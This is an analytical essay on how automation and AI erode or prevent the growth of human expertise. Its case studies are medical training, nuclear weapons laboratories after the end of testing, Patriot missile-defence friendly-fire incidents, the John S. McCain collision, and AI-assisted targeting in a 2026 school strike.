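Natali, Marconi and colleagues review the literature in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025). They distinguish the loss of existing skills from "upskilling inhibition", their term for having fewer opportunities to acquire skills, which is close to never-skilling. They are concerned about physical examination and clinical judgement as well as reading images. There is still little direct evidence of never-skilling in medicine. The Polish colonoscopy study, for instance, included only doctors who had trained before AI arrived.

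Tsim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than those of students with no explanation. The students' confidence also stopped matching their accuracy. The experiment is evidence that wrong advice misleads learners at the time, but not that it leaves them less skilled a year later.

Tsim and colleagues propose that trainees sort their tasks into four groups: tasks to leave to AI, tasks where AI extends skills they already have, tasks where AI supports them but they do the reasoning themselves, and tasks to learn only from human experts. On this view, the harm comes from putting a task in the wrong group, for example by letting AI write a diagnosis that the trainee needs to learn to make.

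The proposal is sensible, but it relies on trainees knowing what they can't yet do. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which 95–98% overestimated their performance with simulated patients. Supervisors would probably have to do much of the sorting, and at present they often don't. In a survey of graduate medical trainees, 85.5% used AI tools and 97.1% had received no formal teaching about them.

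Software may also help trainees learn. Adams and colleagues recommended the Leeds program especially for inexperienced doctors, partly as a teaching device. Myers found that students using INTERNIST-1 frequently wanted to know why it had asked a question, and could look up the reason in its lists. He also thought working on the program had influenced his own diagnostic habits. A good program may teach junior doctors on night shifts when no senior colleague is available.

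In the later trial of the Leeds program, doctors did best when they got both the computer's help and feedback on their own results. Trainee radiologists could read old mammograms with known outcomes, record a rating, and only then see the AI's marks and the correct diagnosis. This would also replace some of the practice they lose if AI cuts how many images radiologists read. To find out whether this method works, hospitals could randomly assign trainees to it or to ordinary work with AI, and test both groups a year later on images that include cancers the software missed.

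### What European law asks of the person checking

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body, as most diagnostic software does. Under Article 14, manufacturers must design such a system so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much, and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Under Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

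Under the original Act, these rules would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Either way, Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of diagnostic software.

Making doctors aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, since research has found that training and instructions don't prevent it. Article 14 doesn't require hospitals to measure how many of the software's mistakes their doctors catch, or how well the doctors work without it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it requires in most cases that two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no such rule for diagnosis, although breast screening has long relied on two readers and AI is now replacing one of them for most women in trials like MASAI.

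## Nuclear weapons laboratories after the end of testing

The scientists who look after America's nuclear weapons lost their most direct feedback when explosive testing stopped in 1992. Los Alamos National Laboratory held its last test that September, just after Congress voted to halt testing, and the government extended the halt indefinitely in 1995. The laboratories must still certify every year that the weapons would work. They now rely on computer simulations, records of past tests and smaller experiments, while the designers who once compared simulations with real explosions are retiring.

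Much of those designers' expertise is in the simulation programs, which their successors use every day. Unlike at AccComp, where managers took FAMSyst away, the successors still have the software, but they can no longer use full-scale tests to find out when it is wrong.

### How designers' judgement got into the codes

Weapons scientists call their simulation programs "codes". By the late 1980s a typical American code had between 100,000 and a million lines. The physics in it was mostly well established, but no computer could work out everything from first principles, so designers had to choose what to leave out and what to approximate. They then compared its predictions with measurements from tests and adjusted the code.

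The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) report in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designers called a prediction within 25% of the measured result "pretty good" and said a code sometimes gave the right answer without anyone knowing why. Experienced designers had a feel for which parts of a code to trust. Newcomers who inherit the code may not know the reasons for its approximations and adjustments.

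### The argument that design knowledge can be lost

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, in Polanyi's sense, which designers pass on by working together. If design stopped and the experienced designers died, they argued, a later generation would have to reinvent part of the work, even with the documents and codes left behind. They called this loss "uninvention" and thought it might help disarmament. The case is unusual in this respect, since few people would welcome a loss of skill among pilots or doctors.

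Their main evidence was interviews, mostly from 1989 to 1991. The reprint in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* lists interviews with 46 current and retired staff of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design American warheads. Interviewees said a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the country had about 50 good designers, down from a peak of 80 around 1976. Another had tried to write a classified textbook containing everything a designer needed to know, but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

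Designers also had to make judgments that no code covered. Factories sent them reports on parts with small nicks and scratches, and the designers decided whether each defect mattered. At Livermore, they handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon.

The laboratories' early history also suggests that weapons design depends on practical experience. In 1942 the planners of Los Alamos expected to need about 40 scientists, assistants and secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, because the practical engineering proved much harder than the physicists had expected. Livermore, which opened in 1952, had access to Los Alamos's documents, but few of its staff had designed a weapon and relations between the laboratories were poor. Its first three tests were failures or disappointments, and the first left the tower that held the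 device standing.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that this evidence is not conclusive. Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos, which could explain its failures. The early physicists may have lacked only ordinary engineering knowledge that someone could have written down. The designers also had a motive to stress their own judgement, because many opposed a test ban, and a ban looks riskier if codes are not enough. But staff who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered, and so did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the codes.

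The interviews also took place before testing ended. They are good evidence of what designers thought they needed, but the idea that the knowledge would fade was still a prediction.

### The pause of 1958

The United States had stopped testing once before, in a three-year voluntary moratorium that began in 1958. Older interviewees remembered that people came to rely more on the codes and believe them more, especially as some senior staff left. One said that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left".

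After testing resumed, the laboratories ran a test of how ageing affected the weapons. It showed that designers had severely underestimated the effects, which cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile. The interviewees were recalling events of 30 years earlier, and hindsight may have sharpened their memories of overconfidence. The test result doesn't depend on memory, but it can't show that more senior staff would have avoided the mistake.

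This was an unusual case of automation complacency because, during the moratorium, even alert designers had no full test to check the software against. Volunteers in the flight-simulation experiments could have caught the automation's failures by looking at the gauges.

Codes and computers have improved enormously since then, so a mistake of that size is less likely today. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected confidence in the codes to grow much more after a permanent ban than it had after 1958, because the improved codes could show an explosion in detailed moving pictures, which are more persuasive than columns of numbers.

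### Three generations of designers

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had done fieldwork at Livermore, described three generations of designers in *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (2005). The first generation invented the weapons with little earlier work to draw on. The second learned as apprentices, by refining existing designs and seeing the results in tests. The third arrived around the end of testing and learned largely from simulations and old data. Gusterson thought the field had long been turning inwards, with more and more effort going into smaller refinements.

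If he is right, the end of testing was not the only cause of the change. Some of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees had called the work bureaucratic and "dull" in the 1980s, when testing was still going on.

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with computers, reported in *Simulation and Its Discontents* (2009) that older designers worried younger ones trusted simulations too readily. The older designers had seen tests contradict their predictions, whereas their successors worked mostly with simulations.

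The worry is plausible, given what happened after 1958, but it is one generation's opinion of another. Older professionals in many fields say similar things about their juniors and are sometimes wrong. The laboratories could have checked by giving both groups the same simulation with a planted mistake and counting how many in each noticed it. They could also have asked both groups to predict the results of old tests, but this is harder to do well. The laboratories don't use a new code until it reproduces past results, so anyone using the code would already have most of the answers.

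The anthropologist Laura McNamara spent six years at Los Alamos, starting in 1997. In *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), she reports that the laboratory hired about 115 scientists and engineers between 1993 and 1996, while more than 400 left. Older staff joked to her that they were dinosaurs. A senior designer pointed out that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, while weapons designers had only ever had the tests, and asked who would certify the experts now.

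But McNamara also met newcomers who were keen to learn. One young physicist worked closely with two of the laboratory's most respected designers, who told him about the testing days and the part intuition played in writing codes. "I'm learning the lore," he said. McNamara concluded that the weapons community was reproducing itself better than MacKenzie and Spinardi had expected, helped by generous funding and a strong sense of mission. She noted that nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the American deterrent, even though many of the most experienced people had gone.

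That is good evidence that the profession survived, but much weaker evidence that its members' judgement is as good as their predecessors', because a decline might not have been visible to outsiders. Unlike crews who use weapons in combat, these designers may go through a whole career without finding out whether they were right.

### When two models fit the same tests

A designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that several different models could explain the same test data, and that one of them might be completely wrong in other circumstances. A made-up example, unrelated to real weapons, shows how. A part scores 100 when new, and engineers have tested parts up to ten years old, with measurements accurate to within 3 points. In model A, the part loses one point a year, so its score at age t is 100 − t. In model B, it wears slowly at first and then faster, with a score of 100 − 0.1t².

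| Age of the part | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 100 |
| 5 years | 95 | 97.5 |
| 10 years | 90 | 90 |
| 30 years | 70 | 10 |

Over the first ten years the two models never differ by more than 2.5 points, so the tests can't distinguish between them. At 30 years they differ by 60 points. An engineer who inherits only model A, already adjusted to match every test, has no obvious reason to doubt it.

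Since about 2000 the laboratories have tried to deal with this problem by stating their uncertainty explicitly, using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. The margin is the predicted performance minus the minimum acceptable performance, and designers want it to be comfortably larger than the uncertainty. If the part needs a score of 60, model A gives a margin of 10 at 30 years. Dividing that margin by an uncertainty of 3 gives a reassuring ratio of about 3.3. If someone thinks of model B, the uncertainty rises to about 60 and the ratio falls below 0.2.

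The method is an improvement because it makes people write down what they don't know, which experts' rules and explanations usually leave out. McNamara mentions a Livermore publication that called the method a better way to certify weapons than testing. But somebody still has to think of model B, and an experienced designer was probably more likely to do so.

The laboratories can rely less on judgement if warheads have wider margins. In 2006 Congress gave $25 million to study a new warhead, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which its supporters said the laboratories could certify without testing. Congress later stopped funding it. The laboratories can also collect more data, for example by measuring 30-year-old parts, and they regularly inspect ageing weapons.

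### Fogbank

Manufacturing knowledge can also disappear. Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. Factory staff made it, and no software had replaced them. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes what happened when the government needed more Fogbank.

A plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s and stopped in the 1990s. By 2000, when the government began planning to refurbish the W76, the plant had dismantled most of the equipment. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and they had kept few records. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge, recognised Fogbank as one of the programme's highest risks and made a sensible plan to build a new facility early enough to leave two years for practice, use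 a small surviving pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material.

The agency carried out none of the three measures properly. The new facility opened about a year late, which halved the time for practice. The pilot plant ran short of money because other weapons had priority. The agency dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Its review of an earlier refurbishment had warned that such assumptions are often wrong.

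In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The extra cost came to $69 million:

| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute material | $23 million |
| Keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready | $24 million |

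Los Alamos published its own account of remaking Fogbank in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that staff had rebuilt the process from historical records because most of the original workers were no longer available. At first, the rebuilt process did not give a usable product. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* highlights the journal article's finding that an impurity was the key. The old material had contained it, apparently without its makers knowing that it mattered.

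If so, interviews with the retired workers alone would not have solved the problem. The workers could have described every step accurately and still left out the impurity, because they had never had to think about it. They would not have had even tacit knowledge of its role. The old process worked partly by luck, and the reason it worked became clear only when somebody tried to repeat it and failed.

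Explanations of the episode differed. GAO blamed poor management and noted that the delay in opening the facility corresponded almost exactly to the delay in the warhead. In a commentary, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation agreed that bad planning had done at least as much damage as the shortage of trained staff. NNSA, in answers the Center also published, put more weight on the difficulty of restarting any complex process and said that retirements had made the restart harder. It added that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

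These explanations are compatible, since the retirements made the work difficult and better management would have left time to relearn it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which favours disarmament, takes the recovery as evidence that existing programmes can maintain the stockpile without new warheads. That inference seems fair for a material that staff can make, examine and make again. The recovery is less reassuring about designers' judgement, because the factory found out that its early batches were bad, whereas a designer without nuclear tests may not get such a clear sign of a mistake.

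In 2000 Los Alamos's simulation models were not good enough to show that a substitute would behave exactly as Fogbank did, and the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests. By 2007 the laboratory was more confident in a substitute because its models had improved. With better software, the programme relied less on a lost skill and more on the people who could judge that software.

### Recording and teaching what the old designers knew

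The laboratories have known about the problem since testing ended. In the 1990s Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts, filmed groups of weapons experts talking about past projects and made searchable transcripts. Los Alamos began archiving old drawings, memos and data. Some retired staff came back to annotate their own work. McNamara watched one of them go through measurements from a 1980s test. Drawing on knowledge he told her was "all in my head," he noted influences on the data that someone without test experience might not know to allow for.

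Los Alamos's senior designers also set up a two-year course called TITANS, in which new designers write a thesis and defend it before experienced ones. Sandia started a programme in which about a dozen junior engineers spend a year learning how the different parts of the lab's weapons work fit together. Such courses teach people to use the archive, which McNamara considered the harder problem. In her view, a memo written during preparations for a test made sense to the people involved, but loses much of its meaning once they have gone.

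She found the effort uneven, however. None of the three laboratories fully committed to preserving knowledge, because most staff were busy with the current stockpile. A congressional commission criticised the Energy Department for having no comprehensive plan. Secrecy was another obstacle. In 1999 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warned that a searchable network of weapons knowledge would be a perfect target for spies, and the laboratories never built the one it described.

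### A chatbot for two million documents

*The knowledge issue* (2026), a special issue of Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine, describes Terrier, a chatbot on the laboratory's classified network that searches more than two million documents. Its developers began by interviewing weapons experts and mapping how the main concepts relate. This was slow, and they calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue eight decades of documents by hand. Language models now summarise the documents and pick out keywords, which experts can review.

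When a researcher types a question, Terrier returns results from relevant documents instead of a general reply written by the model. It also has to check which files each user may see. Jennifer Roos, the project's technical lead, said that "most of the people who created that information are no longer here".

Terrier is probably most useful where former staff wrote a great deal down. The closed Rocky Flats plant in Colorado documented its manufacturing processes in detail, and Los Alamos says those records help people doing similar work today. For Fogbank, a chatbot would have had few records to search. A chatbot could help a young designer find notes like those the retiree was adding to his test data, but only if somebody had written them.

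The laboratory does not treat the archive as a replacement for people. Jason Kritter, who runs the division responsible for it, writes about mentorship and deliberately passing on tacit knowledge, the lessons that manuals and databases don't contain. The codes need similar care. Staff at Los Alamos and Livermore are adapting them to a new generation of supercomputers. This is a good opportunity to ask why an old approximation is there, if someone can still explain it.

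### What has replaced the tests

The laboratories respond to the worry about lost judgement mainly by arguing that they now understand the physics better than the old designers did. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In September 2025 Los Alamos used a proton beam to film how plutonium responds to a violent shock, the first time that facility had done so since 2007. Saryu Fensin, one of the lead scientists, said the images let researchers check the models behind certification at a new level of detail. Los Alamos also makes targets for fusion experiments, including those at Livermore's National Ignition Facility, which now release more energy than goes in, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fusion issue* (2026).

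Such experiments can reveal errors in a code that designers could not find through simulations alone. They also let young scientists make a prediction and see it fail, an experience that Turkle's older designers thought the young lacked. But each experiment checks only some of the physics, and the work can be slow. One recent Los Alamos experiment, an implosion with a harmless metal in place of plutonium, took eight years, which could be a fifth of a scientist's career.

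Los Alamos and Livermore also review each other's assessments. This helps catch one team's blind spots, particularly because the laboratories use separate codes and have long been rivals. It protects less against errors they share, because both adjusted their codes to the same national record of tests. Both are also losing the people who took part in those tests, since a designer who was 30 at the last one turned 64 in 2026.

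## Missile-defence crews and automated targeting

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft that their computers had classified as incoming missiles, killing three airmen. The software's mistakes came to light within days, whereas a nuclear weapons designer can spend a whole career without learning whether a simulation was right. The software took over a skill that earlier crews had practised themselves, telling friend from enemy on a radar screen, but it did not hold a retired worker's knowledge.

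### Where the rules came from

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, missile launchers and a control van. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps track and identify targets, but a person must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, recalls asking a contractor's engineer where the logic of the automatic mode had come from. The engineer said his company had adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because it would fire only in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where there may be many friendly aircraft.

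The Army at first told Patriot units not to use the system's automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to manage each step of the response. Patriot's apparent success against them made the Army confident in the automatic mode, although critics later disputed how many missiles the system had hit.

### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the first shootdown. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles.

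The battery's computer classified objects by features such as their flight path and whether they answered a radio query called IFF ("identification friend or foe"). The Tornado's descent matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and its IFF did not answer. The crew saw a symbol on their display indicating that such a missile was coming straight at them. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

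The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they contacted headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for one type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, and its crew received no warning in the cockpit.

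The Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may count from different moments. The British board of inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so the one-minute figure is probably the better guide to the total time the crew had. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the computer's original classification had been correct, the crew could have been killed while waiting.

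### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, some commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that they could check targets before their batteries fired. Hawley describes how this precaution failed about a week later, when radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

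There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor destroyed the jet, killing the pilot. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He also doubts that the launch crew knew at the time what they had hit.

In between, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

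### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war "a substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

A hypothetical error rate shows why this ratio matters. Suppose the computer recognises every real missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise nine correct alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. If ten batteries saw each flight and made their mistakes independently, they would raise about 41 false alarms, and more than four-fifths of all alarms would be wrong. In a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, the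 same software's alarms would almost always be correct.

The Army had trained its crews for a heavy missile attack. The Defense Science Board found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy attack but not the war they were in. The Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

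### Software faults and training failures

The inquiries found faults of several kinds, and better training could have made up for only some of them.

| Fault | Kind | Could a better-trained crew have made up for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The anti-radiation missile profile covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq had | Software | Possibly, by holding fire |
| IFF performed very poorly, as it had in exercises | Equipment | Partly, by treating silence as weak evidence |
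| Interference produced false missile tracks | Radar and software | Only if there was time to question the track |
| Making a launcher ready in automatic mode let it fire | Design and training | Yes |
| Crews had practised on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms | Training | Yes |

Operational tests before the war had shown that the computer misclassified aircraft. According to Hawley, the developers did not fully correct the problem, and warnings about it did not reach the crews' training. The developers assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's errors but never tested whether they could.

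Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts most of the blame on how the Pentagon buys software. The contractor, Raytheon, fixed the design early and heard from users only near the end, when changes were expensive. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information. This argument is persuasive for the false track but less so for the Tornado, since the British board thought waiting would probably have saved it.

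Giving people more control has its own risks. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. As Ding recounts, the ship's Aegis air-defence system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The display didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive readings themselves during combat. The Patriot crews, by contrast, trusted a computer that was wrong. Crews need the skill to tell whether the computer is wrong or they have misread it, and a display that lets them do so quickly.

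### Automation as a reason to train less

Hawley argues that the Army treated automation as a substitute for skilled crews. In his 2007 account, Patriot's developers assumed its automation would remove many of the human errors of earlier systems and reduce the need for training. After the 1991 war, he says, the Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) explains that automation changes what operators must learn and often makes it harder. The crew of an older system mainly had to know how to carry out an engagement. A Patriot crew also has to know when the computer is likely to be wrong, which requires understanding both its rules and the battle.

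Patriot crews mostly practised fixed routines. The Army's own inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Operators who can't judge the computer's advice have little effect on what the system does. Hawley calls the combination of automation and poor training "a de facto fully automated system".

Much of this is never-skilling rather than a loss of skill. Hawley writes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that becoming competent at such a job takes several years of full-time work, and that the Army's personnel system makes it hard to keep crews in one position that long. Most operators therefore never gained much expertise.

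Hawley has a stake in the question, because he warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992 and his profession studies how people work with machines. But the Army's inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training or recommended changing it. The British board called the Patriot crew "fully trained", which doesn't contradict him, because he objects to the standard they were trained to. A stronger objection is that nobody compared these crews with better-trained ones facing the same tracks, so it is unknown how many shootdowns more training would have prevented.

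In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software that addressed many of the faults from the war. Hawley's team, which helped to evaluate it, reported that crews completed their training events without reaching the required performance, and that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". The improved software was evidently not enough to fix these problems, though the test couldn't show whether better training would have fixed them.

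### What the Army changed

The Army added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system fires. It also began teaching trainees to question the computer's classifications and gave them practice on incidents like those of 2003. Hawley's team tested a training course built on repeated practice with difficult cases, with positive results. Units could then buy the extra equipment, but the Army did little to change its teaching methods, which Hawley considered more important.

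Progress on training was slow. In the 2011 article, Hawley quotes the Pentagon's testing chief, who had concluded from the latest trial that operating Patriot took more expertise than Army training provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still not much longer, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop trainer that Army researchers developed for less experienced crews.

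Tighter human control can also leave troops exposed. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, and the rule did no harm mainly because Iraq fired no more of them. Hawley himself supports highly automatic operation against a mass missile attack, when people who insist on checking each target could be overwhelmed.

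Aircraft are still at risk of being shot down by their own side. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* mentions that a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both crew members ejected safely.

### The John S. McCain

Patriot crews trusted their software too much, whereas sailors on the destroyer John S. McCain did not understand theirs. On 21 August 2017 the ship turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew used a touch-screen system to steer the ship and control its two propellers. They depended on it to carry out a basic skill, although it did not make expert decisions for them.

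The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its report in 2019. The captain had seen the helmsman struggling and ordered another sailor to take over the propellers. During the handover, the crew accidentally transferred the steering to the second sailor's station as well, and the helmsman believed the steering had failed. The two propeller controls were not linked, so when the second sailor tried to slow the ship, he slowed only one propeller, which made the ship turn more sharply. The crew regained control after about three minutes, too late to avoid the tanker.

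The ship was in a backup steering mode that let one station take control from another without that station's agreement. Ding writes that the captain had got used to this mode partly because he could not understand some of the system's automatic functions. Other sailors told the Navy that they regularly switched off the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident and ignored fault messages because the displays were hard to read.

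The NTSB concluded that the touch-screen design had made the sailors' errors more likely, but it gave the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The two findings are consistent, since a confusing control requires more training than a simple one.

The Navy first blamed the crew and dismissed the ship's top officers. It then surveyed crews across the fleet, who "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls. In August 2019 it announced that it would bring back physical throttles and simplify the touch screens. Ding saw no evidence that sailors would help design the new controls.

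### A little knowledge of AI

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether people who know more about AI are better at deciding when to trust it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some of them advice described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers looked at whether participants changed their answers to match the advice, and compared this with their background in AI.

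People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

The experiment suggests that a short introduction to a system could make operators trust it more without teaching them when it fails, which is roughly what Hawley thinks happened with Patriot. But it is only indirect evidence for that. The researchers assigned the advice at random but not the participants' knowledge of AI, so people who knew more may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public doing a short task without the danger of a missile attack.

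### Maven and the school in Minab

Newer military software also helps choose what to attack. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence and recommends targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November 2026, reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but it does not show how long anyone spent on a single target, because many teams work at once and can prepare targets in advance.

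On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. They killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths in all and saw grounds to believe the attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Newsweek says US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI for the strike on an Iranian school. Much of the detail comes from a Bloomberg investigation that quoted officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises the investigation. Its headline overstates how far the officials blamed AI, since they also mentioned old satellite images and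 staffing cuts. Bloomberg reported separately that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The company has an interest in saying so, but its denial fits the officials' account. If a military database wrongly listed the school as a military building, Maven could have processed the entry correctly and still recommended the school as a target. The fault would then lie with whoever should have updated the entry and with those who approved the target without checking it.

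David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person also fired the Patriot missile at the Tornado. Human approval of the strike was a useful check only if the person giving it could see how old the images were, had time to look for newer ones, and had enough skill to doubt the recommendation.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, nearly nine months after the strike. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in July that members of Congress wanted them released, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. According to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, investigators had begun interviewing service members in the spring, but the Pentagon had delayed a separate review of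 the intelligence. The British government took 14 months to publish its summary on the Tornado, so the wait is not yet unusual. Until the findings appear, nobody outside the inquiry can judge how much Maven contributed.

According to Erfan, the military relied on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours, after staffing cuts at the office responsible for protecting civilians. If that is right, the Pentagon removed people who might have caught the error while software was producing more targets for them to check.

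### What US policy requires of operators

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services must provide training and review it periodically, so that operators and commanders understand a system's capabilities and limits in realistic conditions. The controls must be readily understandable to trained operators.

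These requirements are sensible and address the main training failure in the Patriot cases. But the directive does not set a minimum number of training hours or specify how often operators must show they can catch the system's mistakes. It is also debatable whether its rules cover software such as Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire.

Hawley is sceptical of general rules of this kind. Patriot had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which he says nobody clearly defined. Officials could claim to meet it by having somebody sit at the controls. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and finds that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. A service's training and habits may therefore matter more than the directive's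 wording.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that the armed forces should rely more on soldiers' character and practical judgement, including qualities that nobody can measure. The paper is right that no rule book can anticipate every situation. But the Patriot crews needed more than good character, because they had about a minute to decide, the symbol on their screens was misleading, and nobody had trained them in how the computer went wrong. An army that doesn't measure judgement at all will also find it hard to notice when its soldiers lack it.

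The Army could measure at least part of a crew's ability to overrule the computer correctly. Trainers could add friendly aircraft displayed as missiles to Patriot exercises without warning, and record how often crews held their fire. They would also have to count the real missiles that crews wrongly let through, since a crew that never fired would get a perfect score on the first measure. The Army assesses Patriot units' readiness only by how their equipment is maintained and replaced, according to DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*. A unit could therefore be rated ready even if nobody in it had ever correctly overruled the computer.

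## Factories that record the knowledge of veteran operators

Unlike Patriot's designers, who did not draw on the crews who had done the job before, some factories have set out to put their veteran operators' knowledge into software before the veterans retire. The Japanese chemical company Daicel did this at its Aboshi plant, where it says it recorded millions of its operators' decisions and tripled labour productivity. By then, many operators in such industries had moved from working beside their machines to reading about them on screens, a change the American researcher Shoshana Zuboff studied in the 1980s.

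### From the mill floor to the control room

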